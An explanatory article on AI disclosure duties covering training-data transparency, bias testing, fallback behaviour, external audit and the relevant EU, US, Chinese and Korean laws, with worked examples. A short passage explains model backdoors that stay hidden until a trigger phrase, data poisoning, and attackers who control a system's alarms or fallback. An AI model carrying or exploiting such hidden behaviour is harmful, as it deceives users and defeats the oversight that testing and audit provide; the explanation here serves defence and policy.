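# Disclosing AI training data, bias handling and fallback behaviour: duties, practice and external audit

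## What has to be disclosed, and to whom

AI disclosure is the practice of telling people outside a company how it built an AI system and how that system behaves. Academic researchers have long published their methods and often their data. The companies behind today's leading models publish much less. They regard their data and methods as trade secrets. Copyright holders are also suing several of them over the material they collected, so a full account could be used as evidence against them. Legislators, notably in the European Union and California, have begun to require partial disclosure anyway.

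Disclosure covers what a model learned from, how its developer tested for and reduced unfair treatment of groups of people, and what the system does when it cannot or should not operate normally. Much of the debate concerns general-purpose models, which can be used for many tasks and which the EU regulates separately from the systems built on them. A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses it in its own work. If a hospital buys a chatbot for its front desk, the hospital is a deployer, and both the firm that sold the chatbot and the company whose model runs inside it are providers.

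### Making a model, and what stays hidden

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI development as a series of stages that overlap in practice. The first is data collection. Developers copy web pages with crawlers, which are programs that move through the web and save what they find. They also license archives, pay people to write examples, keep users' conversations and generate text with other models. Training data means all of this material, at whatever stage the model learns from it. A website's owner may notice a crawler's visit but not know the reasons for it. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points out that outsiders do not know how the crawlers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI find and prioritise pages. These choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites.

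Developers then filter the data they have collected, deleting duplicates, harmful content and some private or dangerous material, and adjust the balance of topics and languages. A page that a crawler copied may therefore never be used in training. Outsiders rarely see the filtering rules and almost never see the discarded material.

In the first large pass over the data, called pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples. When it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The finished weights hold patterns rather than the documents themselves, so nobody can identify the sources by inspecting them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, and that even deliberate extraction recovers only some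 of its training data.

Post-training follows and shapes how the model answers, refuses and acts. Developers train the model further on selected examples and reward it for answers that human raters prefer and for correct solutions to problems with checkable answers. They may also train it to imitate a stronger model's outputs. The raters' instructions and the rules for rewards matter a good deal at this stage, but companies seldom publish either in full.

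The public uses AI systems, and a model is only one part of a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Such systems often include filters that block harmful requests or answers. Users see the reply but usually not which component produced it. Developers keep changing a system after release, so an accurate description can go out of date without any announcement. Most users of a closed model have black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets someone inspect the model's weights and internal activity. A developer that releases its weights for download gives everyone white-box access to the model, but not access to its training data.

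*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, 20 of them about data. Training data was among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. The scores are not quite comparable, because the team rewrote the indicators and added companies in between, but some of the decline reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM scored 95, which suggests that other companies could disclose much of what they withhold.

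### Training, bias and fallback

Training disclosure covers the training data and what the developer did with it, from collection through post-training. Its best-known form is the public summary of training content that Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires, which follows a template from the European Commission.

Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people, measured by a stated metric. If a recruitment tool shortlists 30 of every 100 qualified men and 24 of every 100 qualified women, the gap in selection rate among qualified applicants is six percentage points. The same tool might look better or worse on another metric. Shen and colleagues argue that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, since a developer can correct for a skewed dataset by giving extra weight to examples from a minority. An account of bias handling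 therefore has to cover the tests and corrections as well as the data.

A fallback is what a system does instead of its normal operation, such as refusing, switching to another model, handing the task to a person or stopping. The word covers three quite different situations.

In the most familiar kind of fallback behaviour, a safeguard triggers. For example, a filter flags a question about nerve agents, and the system either refuses it or passes it to a different, usually weaker, model, which is called a model fallback. The system is working as the developer intended, but outsiders have no list of the topics that trigger the safeguard, no figure for how often it stops harmless requests, and no sign that another model has answered.

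A component can also fail without anyone attacking it, for example when the filter crashes or a search tool stops responding. Engineers say that a system fails closed if it stops until the component recovers, and fails open if it continues without it. A chatbot that fails open when its filter crashes looks normal to its users.

A system is compromised when an attacker has altered or controls the data, weights, instructions, tools or accounts it relies on. One example is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only on a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model can pass tests that do not include the trigger. Compromise is harder to plan for than a breakdown because the attacker may also control the alarm, the logs or the fallback itself. A useful disclosure identifies the safeguards the attacker cannot reach: who can cut the system off, how they would do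 it, and which clean copy they would restore.

### Disclosure, assurance and audit

If a provider states that its chatbot stops answering whenever the content filter goes down, that is a disclosure, but the reader's only evidence for it is the provider's statement.

Security assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system resists stated attacks and fails in a stated way. The provider could start by switching the filter off 50 times and recording that the chatbot stopped each time. However, a chatbot that carries on in one case out of 20 would still pass all 50 trials about 8% of the time (0.95 to the power of 50). The test also covers only a breakdown of the filter, not an attacker who leaves it running and makes it approve everything.

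An external audit is an examination against stated criteria by a party independent of the developer. In an audit of fallback behaviour, the auditor would choose when failures occur, observe what happens and report the result. Audits need not concern security; one might examine only whether a company paid its data workers as it claimed. An auditor can also confirm that a disclosure is complete and honest even if the system it describes is easy to break into.

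### Datasheets and model cards

The written forms of disclosure are older than the laws. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and six colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet records a dataset's purpose, contents, collection method and suitable uses. Researchers at Google followed in 2019 with model cards, which have set sections such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". The format spread after Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, adopted it.

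Model cards have gaps in areas that the newer duties cover. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten published cards with 26 AI ethics guidelines and several other documents. Developers wrote mostly about capability and reliability and tended to overlook fairness. The paper also distinguishes safety, meaning robust and error-free behaviour, from security, meaning protection against external threats. It found that 16 of the 26 guidelines require developers to explain their security measures, but none of the ten cards met this requirement. The sample is small and comes from a platform for downloadable models, not from closed services.

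Orr criticises dataset documentation in general because developers write it afterwards and present improvised decisions as a tidy sequence, so the reader cannot tell where the developers might have chosen differently.

### Four recipients

The public is the most mixed audience, including users, journalists, researchers and the people whose writing or personal details ended up in a dataset. Few users will work through a long technical account, and Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for intermediaries who can explain them, such as academics and nonprofits. People with a stake in particular material need a much narrower disclosure that answers their questions about that material.

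Downstream businesses, which build on or use someone else's model, need to know which languages and populations the provider tested it on, its known weaknesses and its fallback behaviour. For example, a pharmacy that runs its chatbot on a rented model has to know whether a blocked question returns an error, a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, because its own staff will deal with the customer.

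Regulators have to be able to check the statements they receive. According to Shen and colleagues, confirming a claim about personal information may require access to the training dataset, and confirming a claim about data quality may require the source code that processed the data. Auditors need comparable access and agreed criteria. White-box access is much more useful than black-box access for detecting backdoors, because an auditor who can only send inputs has to find the trigger by chance.

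What a developer can reasonably refuse to disclose also depends on who would receive it. BSA, a software industry association, objected to a Japanese draft code because it emphasised transparency to the public over transparency to regulators and downstream AI providers. BSA argued that publishing details such as lists of URLs would expose trade secrets without serving rights holders. The concern about trade secrets is much weaker when the recipient is a regulator bound to confidentiality, but an author learns nothing from a confidential filing.

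### Levels of data disclosure

Shen and colleagues sort data disclosures by what the developer hands over. Level 1 is documents about the data, and Level 2 is access to the data or to answers drawn from it.

| Level | What the developer provides | What the recipient can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1a Dataset information | Size, types of source, processing, presence of personal, copyrighted or synthetic material | Whether a kind of material is present |
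| 1b Supply chain information | Who collected the data, when and how; consent, licences, vendors, workers' pay | Whether the developer reports having permission, and on what terms |
| 2a Membership access | A yes or no for a given document | Whether one particular work is present |
| 2b Subset access | Part of the data, samples of it, or the prompts that generated it | What the data looks like; whether it is representative, if the sample is large and random |
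| 2c Full data access | The entire dataset for one or more parts of training, validation and testing | All of the above, for those parts |

A writer who posts short stories on her own website may want to know whether a company trained its model on them. At level 1a, she can read OpenAI's summary under California's law. As Orr describes it, the summary lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Her stories are publicly available, so she learns only that they may be included. She could learn more at level 1b. If the company gave its crawler's name and the dates of collection, she could check her site's logs for a visit. A visit would show that the company copied a page, but not that the page stayed in the training data after filtering.

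A random sample would hardly help a writer who wants to know whether her work is in the dataset. Suppose the dataset holds a billion documents, 200 of them hers, and the company releases 100,000 at random. The chance that any of hers appears is about 2%. The same sample would be useful to an auditor, though. If 1% of the documents were in Welsh, the auditor could estimate that share to within about 0.06 of a percentage point, 19 times out of 20. Full access would let the writer search for her own work, but it would also expose everyone else's personal data and licensed work to her.

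She needs level 2a, because questioning the model is a poor substitute. A membership test checks whether a given document was in the training data, and with black-box access it has to rely on the model's outputs. A model may have been trained on her story and never reproduce it. Shen and colleagues also point to research in which models completed passages word for word that were not in their training data.

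Even a direct yes-or-no answer depends on what counts as inclusion. Her story might be in the dataset as a copy on a fan site, a translation or three paragraphs quoted in a review. A search for her own URL would miss these, so the company could truthfully answer no. She also couldn't check the answer without access to the dataset.

In a petition to the UK Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan called for disclosure "in enough detail for creators to identify use of their work". The petition received more than 10,000 signatures, and the government replied in August 2026 that it would look at best practice.

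In January 2026, Shen and colleagues found no policy that mandated membership access. Japan has since partly provided for it in the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, a non-binding code that lets a company decline a principle if it explains why. Under the second principle, a company says whether a given URL was in its training or validation data if it can easily check. The person asking must be in legal proceedings to protect their rights, or preparing them, so a writer would have to prepare a case before she could find out whether her page was in the data.

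Five companies filed their responses on the first day (春夏冬, 2026, *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*). SB Intuitions agreed to answer individual inquiries about training data within what it judges reasonable, given the records it keeps. Google declined, saying that a model does not store its source data or URLs, that there is currently no reliable way to tell outsiders whether a URL was used in training, and that answers might reveal sensitive information. ABEJA declined because it does not hold the crawled URLs for its training datasets.

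The trade association CCIA (2026) had likewise argued that models do not keep source materials as separate records and that nobody can trace what a single item contributed. That is true of models, but the writer is asking about the dataset. A developer that kept its files can search them for a URL without solving the hard research problem of tracing which sources shaped an answer. CCIA's other objection, the burden of answering individual requests at scale, is stronger. ABEJA's reason is also stronger, though a developer decides which records to keep when it collects the data.

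## Finding which disclosure duties apply

In both the EU and the United States, AI disclosure duties come from several statutes with different aims, such as protecting copyright, preventing catastrophes and making hiring fair. Each statute covers only some companies and subjects. To find its duties, a company has to establish its role, whether it supplies a model or a system, what the product is for, where the people it affects are, and which dates matter.

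### Role, product, use, market and date

The EU AI Act and Colorado's AI law set separate duties for providers (which Colorado calls developers) and deployers. A company can be both, and its role can change. If a business starts using a general chatbot to rank job applicants, Article 25 of the Act makes it the provider of a high-risk system, and the original provider must help it comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 and lists what this help includes: technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". The original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, and a line in the terms of use may be enough to do that.

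Which articles of the Act apply depends on whether the product is a model or a system. Articles 53 and 55 cover general-purpose models, while Articles 10 to 15 cover high-risk systems. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model (trains it further on its own examples) usually supplies only a system. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, it becomes the provider of a new model if the extra training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, though this threshold is indicative, not a fixed rule.

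The strictest duties apply only to sensitive uses. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and school admissions. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts, and AI used as a safety component in those products can also be high-risk. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the high-risk classification, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Colorado regulates "consequential decisions" in seven domains: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. Its statute excludes a conversational tool if nobody markets or configures it for such decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids using it for them.

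A company's disclosure duties depend much more on where its customers and job applicants are than on where it has its head office. The AI Act applies to a provider anywhere in the world that puts a product on the EU market. Colorado's law protects job applicants who live in the state, so an employer based in another state that does business in Colorado may have to notify them.

The company needs to know when its product was released and when each duty starts, because several laws set less strict requirements for older products.

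### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 53 has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation that national authorities and the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body for AI) can request. They must also give a shorter set of documents to companies that build systems on the model, and publish the summary of training content.

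The documentation for regulators covers how the provider obtained and selected its data and, where applicable, its methods for detecting bias. The documents for downstream companies cover the type and origin of the data but do not have to report a bias test. Neither set has to describe a fallback. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights, must still publish the public summary but is exempt from both sets of documents unless the model carries systemic risk.

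The European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives enforcement dates of August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones. A model released in 2024 may therefore have no public summary of its training data until August 2027.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers must test these models against attacks, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, but Article 55 does not require them to make any of this public.

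The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Its Transparency chapter provides a form for documenting the model, and its Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy that Article 53 also requires. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It is more specific than Article 55, requiring signatories to send the AI Office a written risk framework and a report on each model, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days.

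The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Safety and Security chapter is optional for providers without a model with systemic risk, and the list does not show which smaller signatories accepted it. Companies that did not sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance by other means.

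### High-risk systems after the Omnibus

The rules for high-risk systems are the only ones in the EU or the United States that cover training, bias and fallback together. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for possible biases and take measures against them. Article 11 requires technical documentation for authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that certify products. This documentation covers where the data came from and how the provider measured potentially discriminatory effects. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

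Under Article 13 the deployer receives instructions for use, which cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and the arrangements for human oversight. Where appropriate, they also cover how well the system performs for particular groups and what data the provider used. These articles give a rejected job applicant no right to the instructions or the technical documentation.

Article 15 requires the system to withstand faults and attacks, including data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to do this, but the provider may choose another. The instructions must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. A deployer could learn from them that a system tolerates a failed component, but not exactly what the system does when the component fails. Under the Omnibus, a product that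 meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

These articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. The Omnibus gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, so that some requirements can be limited. A maker of medical devices therefore cannot yet draw up a final list of its duties.

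Older systems are a large exception. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recital in the Act equates this with a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. That test is hard to apply to a product that never had an initial assessment, because there was no point at which its changes could be planned. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every change in the full text of the Act and is useful for checking the current wording.

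### State laws in the United States

California's AB 2013 is the nearest American counterpart to the EU's public summary. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers that release a new or substantially modified generative system in California to publish documentation of the training data on their websites, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). The statute applies to both small and large developers, but does not require them to disclose bias tests or fallbacks. xAI has challenged it in court.

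SB 53, also Californian, concerns catastrophic risk. It applies to frontier developers, which train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. One category of incident is the unauthorised copying or alteration of model weights, but it includes only cases that result in death or injury.

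New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It began as a broader law, but the legislature replaced its computation-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Act still differs from California's law in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so the list of disclosures may grow.

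Colorado has replaced its 2024 AI Act, which many older guides still describe. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), signed on 14 May 2026, applies from 1 January 2027. Developers must describe the categories of training data to deployers, as far as they know them, and provide known limitations and instructions for human review. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the technology's role in plain language. The person can ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The new act does not require developers to report bias tests.

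The details are less settled, because the attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules. The *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (Colorado Attorney General's Office, 2026) set a hearing for 26 October. According to Byte Back (2026), the draft extends duties to "midstream" developers, who come between the original developer and the deployer.

Enforcement may also start late. *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) reports that, in a lawsuit over the old act, Colorado agreed to delay enforcement until 14 days after the court ruled on a motion from xAI. xAI would file that motion no sooner than 28 days after the rulemaking ended. If the rulemaking ended on 1 January, xAI filed on the earliest permitted day and the court ruled that same day, enforcement could begin on 12 February. The agreement anticipated a successor to the old act but predates the new one, so a company would be unwise to rely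 on the delay.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress has passed no statute that pre-empts, or displaces, state AI laws. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

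Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the opposing view of Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Butler is a campaigner on the issue, but companies do have to follow a state law until Congress legislates or a court blocks it.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, could change that. Its July version would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate many of the same areas. AB 2013 seems less likely to be affected because it concerns training data. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, called for "floor preemption" instead, which would let more protective state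 laws stand. For example, New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident would still apply if the federal deadline were 15 days.

### China and South Korea

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require disclosure mainly to the state. Under Article 19, providers under inspection must explain the source, scale and types of their training data, and their labelling rules, to the authorities. Article 4 requires measures against discrimination. TC260-003, a 2024 technical document, goes further on fallback behaviour than any Western law. It has providers check that their models refuse at least 95% of a set of questions they should refuse and at most 5% of a set they should answer. Providers submit this assessment to regulators, not to users.

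South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in hiring. For high-impact systems, Article 34 also requires a plan for explaining the results, the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data, as far as this is technically possible.

### Who owes what

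The main duties and their dates, as of early December 2026, are as follows.

| Duty | Recipient | Subject | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 53, technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Training; methods for detecting bias | 2 August 2025; older models 2 August 2027 |
| EU Article 53, downstream documents | Companies building on the model | Training; capabilities and limits | Same |
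| EU Article 53, public summary | Public | Training | Same |
| EU Article 55 | AI Office | Systemic risks; serious incidents | Same |
| EU Articles 10, 11 and 15, technical documentation | Authorities and notified bodies | Training, bias and some fallback | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| EU Articles 13 and 15, instructions for use | Deployers | Some training, bias and fallback | Same |
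| California AB 2013 | Public | Training | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Catastrophic risks; incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Public; state authorities | Catastrophic risks; incidents | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployers, then people they decide about | Training, in categories; human review | 1 January 2027 |
| China, Interim Measures | Authorities | Training; refusal rates through TC260-003 | 15 August 2023 |
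| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Users | Training, in overview | 22 January 2026 |

### A hiring tool in Paris and Los Angeles

Suppose a company fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model on 40,000 past job applications. The resulting tool scores applicants and writes a short note on each. In January 2027 the company sells it to one retailer in Paris and another in Los Angeles.

The company is the provider of a system, and the retailers are deployers. To check whether it has also become a model provider, the company can compare the computation for its own training with a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, it needed about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10^23. Training on the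 applications, at 1,250 tokens each, takes 2.4 × 10^18 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The duties under Article 53 therefore stay with the original developer.

The Paris retailer will use the system for hiring, which is high-risk under Annex III. But the sale comes 11 months before the rules apply, so the system stays outside them until its design changes significantly. In the meantime, French labour law requires the retailer to tell applicants about its recruitment methods, and EU data protection law requires it to explain the logic behind any fully automated decisions.

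Suppose the company replaces the underlying model in March 2028. That would very probably count as a significant change, and Articles 10, 11, 13 and 15 would apply. The company would need to know how the new model's developer chose its data. An open-source developer may not have to give it downstream documentation under Article 53. However, the amended Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, and the exemption for open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. A developer that lets anyone download its weights seems unlikely to negotiate with thousands of users individually, although standard terms might be enough. The company should find out what documentation is available before it chooses a model.

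In Los Angeles, AB 2013 may apply because the tool generates text and fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification. It is less clear that a product sold only to employers counts as publicly available to Californians, so publishing a summary would be cautious. SB 53 does not apply, because the company trains nothing close to a frontier model.

California's civil rights rules have covered hiring tools since October 2025. According to Pillsbury's *California AI Law Table*, employers must prevent discrimination, keep records for four years and oversee their vendors. The retailer will probably ask for bias tests, but its right to see them depends on the contract. From 1 January 2027, state privacy rules will also require many businesses to notify people before using automated technology to make hiring decisions without real human involvement. *California Closes Legislative Session with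 Significant AI and Privacy Developments* describes another new state law, SB 947, which limits automated discipline and dismissal from July 2027. Despite its broader title, SB 947 would not affect the screening of applicants.

| Subject | Paris, at the time of sale | Paris, after the change in 2028 | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Nothing from the company; a public summary from the model's developer | Technical documentation; relevant details in the instructions | A public summary, if AB 2013 applies |
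| Bias | No AI-specific disclosure | Tests in the documentation; results by group where appropriate | Employer's records, but no published test |
| Fallback | No AI-specific disclosure | Human oversight, robustness and known risks | No description of failures or model switching |

If the Los Angeles retailer also does business in Colorado and a Denver resident applies, the company may owe the retailer Colorado's documentation too.

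### Fallback outside the high-risk class

Most AI products, such as a pharmacy chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and cough medicine, are not high-risk. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, so customers must know they are dealing with a machine. None of the EU and American AI laws in the table requires anyone to tell them that a filter blocked their question, that a weaker model answered it, or that the filter had crashed and the chatbot kept running without it.

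The pharmacy itself is not much better off. Its supplier may receive documents about the underlying model under Article 53, but these may not cover filters and model switching, which are usually part of the system around the model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover safeguards only where catastrophic risk is involved. Breach-notification laws cover leaked personal data, so they may not apply if an attacker only rewrites a chatbot's instructions.

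A provider can be legally required to have a safeguard without being required to describe it. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that can foreseeably produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The Omnibus suggests measures such as refusal training and output filters, but does not require providers to publish which ones they chose or how often they fail. Similarly, it allows providers of ordinary systems to use sensitive personal data to look for bias, but expressly does not oblige them to look for it.

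A business customer can use its contract to fill some of these gaps. The pharmacy could require its supplier to state what the system returns when it blocks a question, to mark answers from a substitute model and to report any period when the filter was out of service. The pharmacy's customers would see this information only if the pharmacy passed it on.

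## Writing the training data summary

Providers of general-purpose models have to write their public summary using the form attached to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which appeared nine days before the duty took effect. The summary covers every stage of training and all the material the model learned from, whether or not anyone holds rights in it. It does not have to cover documents that a system only looks up while answering a question, so it can leave out a newspaper that a chatbot quotes every day if the model never trained on the newspaper's articles.

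The provider must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the EU market, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model.

### The three sections of the template

Section 1 gives the provider, the model, its release date and the overall size of the training data. The provider ticks the kinds of material it used and a size band for each. The bands for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. For images the boundaries are 1 million and 1 billion, and for audio and video they are 10,000 and 1 million hours. These figures describe the data after filtering, so they do not show how much the provider collected. The provider also gives the latest date of collection, the languages and the types of content, such as fiction, press articles or source code.

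Section 2 covers six kinds of data source, and the level of detail varies a great deal between them.

Publicly available datasets are ready-made collections that anyone can download for free. The best known is Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages. The provider must name and link to every "large" dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the data in all the public datasets it used for that kind of material. It can describe smaller ones in general terms.

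The disclosure required for private third-party datasets depends on who supplied them. If rights holders licensed the data, the provider only has to confirm this and tick the boxes for the kinds of material included. If the data came from someone else, such as a data broker, the provider names the main datasets that are publicly known and describes the rest.

Providers must give the most detail about data they crawled themselves. They give the crawler's name and purpose, the period of collection, the types of website, and the crawler's behaviour at paywalls and other barriers. They must also list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% of domains or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer.

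For user data, the provider answers two yes-or-no questions: whether it trained on conversations with its AI model, and whether it trained on data from its other products. If it used data from other products, it describes those products. For synthetic data, meaning text or images that another model generated, it names the models that are on the market and gives some information about any others. The sixth kind is everything else, such as scanned books and examples made by paid workers.

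Section 3 covers data processing. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the rights holder has not opted out. The provider describes which opt-outs it respected. One common way to opt out is robots.txt, a file on a website that lists the pages crawlers should not copy. The provider also describes in general terms how it removed illegal content. It does not have to describe the filters that select data to make the model more capable, although these filters can strongly affect what the model learns.

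### A worked summary

Suppose a company with 900 employees trains a text-only model called Tern on 12 trillion tokens. The middle column below shows what the company knows, and the right column shows what it has to publish.

| Template section | The company's records | The published summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 Size | 12 trillion tokens | "More than 10 trillion tokens" |
| 2.1 Public datasets | 4 trillion tokens in 53 datasets | Names and links for three; a general description of the other 50 |
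| 2.2.1 Licensed data | 300 billion tokens from 14 publishers | "Yes"; text |
| 2.2.2 Other private data | 200 billion tokens from a broker, not publicly known | "Yes"; text; a general description |
| 2.3 Crawled data | 6 trillion tokens from 2 million domains | The crawler and its behaviour; dates; types of site; 200,000 domain names |
| 2.4 User data | 100 billion tokens from a chatbot and an email service | "Yes" twice; a description of the two services |
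| 2.5 Synthetic data | 1.3 trillion tokens, mostly from a competitor's model | "Yes"; text; the names of the models |
| 2.6 Other sources | 100 billion tokens from scanned books and paid writers | A short description |
| 3 Processing | 31 filters; a log of opt-outs | The opt-outs respected; how the company removed illegal content |

Users of the email service would find out from the summary that the company trained on data from the service. The competitor would find out that Tern learned from its model's outputs, which its terms of use may forbid. A large newspaper could look for its domain in the list.

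The size band is much less informative. A model trained on 120 trillion tokens would have the same entry as Tern. The middle band's upper limit is 10,000 times its lower limit, so it includes both a model trained on 2 billion tokens, equivalent to 16,000 books of 125,000 tokens each, and one trained on 9 trillion, equivalent to 72 million books. The summary also omits the proportions. Synthetic text makes up 11% of Tern's training data, but the company would tick the same box if the share were 90%.

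The 3% rule can leave large datasets unnamed. Tern's public datasets total 4 trillion tokens, so the threshold is 120 billion. Three datasets exceed it: Common Crawl with 3.1 trillion tokens, a collection of source code with 400 billion, and a collection of research papers with 250 billion. A dataset of 100 billion tokens, enough for 800,000 books, could go unnamed. The threshold also rises as a company adds public data. If Tern added another 5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, the threshold would be 270 billion, and Tern would no longer have to name the collection of research papers.

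How much the domain list reveals depends on how unevenly the text is spread across websites. Suppose site sizes follow Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the second-largest site has half as much text as the largest, the third has a third as much, and so on. If the largest site has C tokens, the total is C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/2,000,000), or about 15.1 × C. Since the total is 6 trillion tokens, C is about 400 billion. The last site on the list, at rank 200,000, would have about 2 million tokens, or 16 books' worth.

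The listed sites would then hold about 85% of the crawled text. The list would be enough to judge what sort of material the model learned from, but it would omit 1.8 million sites. If a writer had 400,000 tokens of short stories on her own website, the site would rank about one millionth, so she could not tell from the list whether the company had used them. If she had posted them on a large platform instead, the list would probably include the platform's domain, but she still could not tell whether the company had copied her pages.

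A small company would list only 1,000 sites. On the same assumptions, those sites contain about half of the text, and the smallest of them has about 400 million tokens.

Common Crawl creates a larger gap. Because it counts as a public dataset, the company does not have to list the domains in it. The domain rule therefore does not cover more than a third of Tern's web text, 3.1 trillion tokens out of 9.1 trillion. Common Crawl publishes an index of its pages, so the writer could search for her site there, but only if she knew which of its many releases the company had used.

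### Modified models

A company that modifies someone else's model enough to become the provider of a new one only has to describe the data it used for the modification. It must also name the original model and link to that model's summary, if there is one.

Suppose a second company trains Tern on another 5 trillion tokens. This takes about 42% as much computation as the original training, which is above the Commission's indicative threshold of one third, so the company becomes a model provider. Its summary covers only the 5 trillion tokens and puts them in the middle band. The finished model has been trained on 17 trillion, so a reader needs both companies' summaries to see what all of its training data covers.

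If the second company used 3 trillion tokens instead, it would stay below the threshold, at 25%, and would probably not have to provide a summary, even though that many tokens could hold the text of 24 million books.

The original summary may also be missing, because older models do not need one until August 2027. Even then, developers of older models can leave out information that they no longer have or that would be a disproportionate burden to retrieve, as long as they state and justify the gaps.

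Similar rules apply when a provider develops its own model further. It can use one summary for several versions only if their summaries would be identical. Otherwise, it can publish a short summary of the added data for each version, with a link to the original. If it keeps training a model that is already on the market, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data significantly changes its content.

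### California's twelve items

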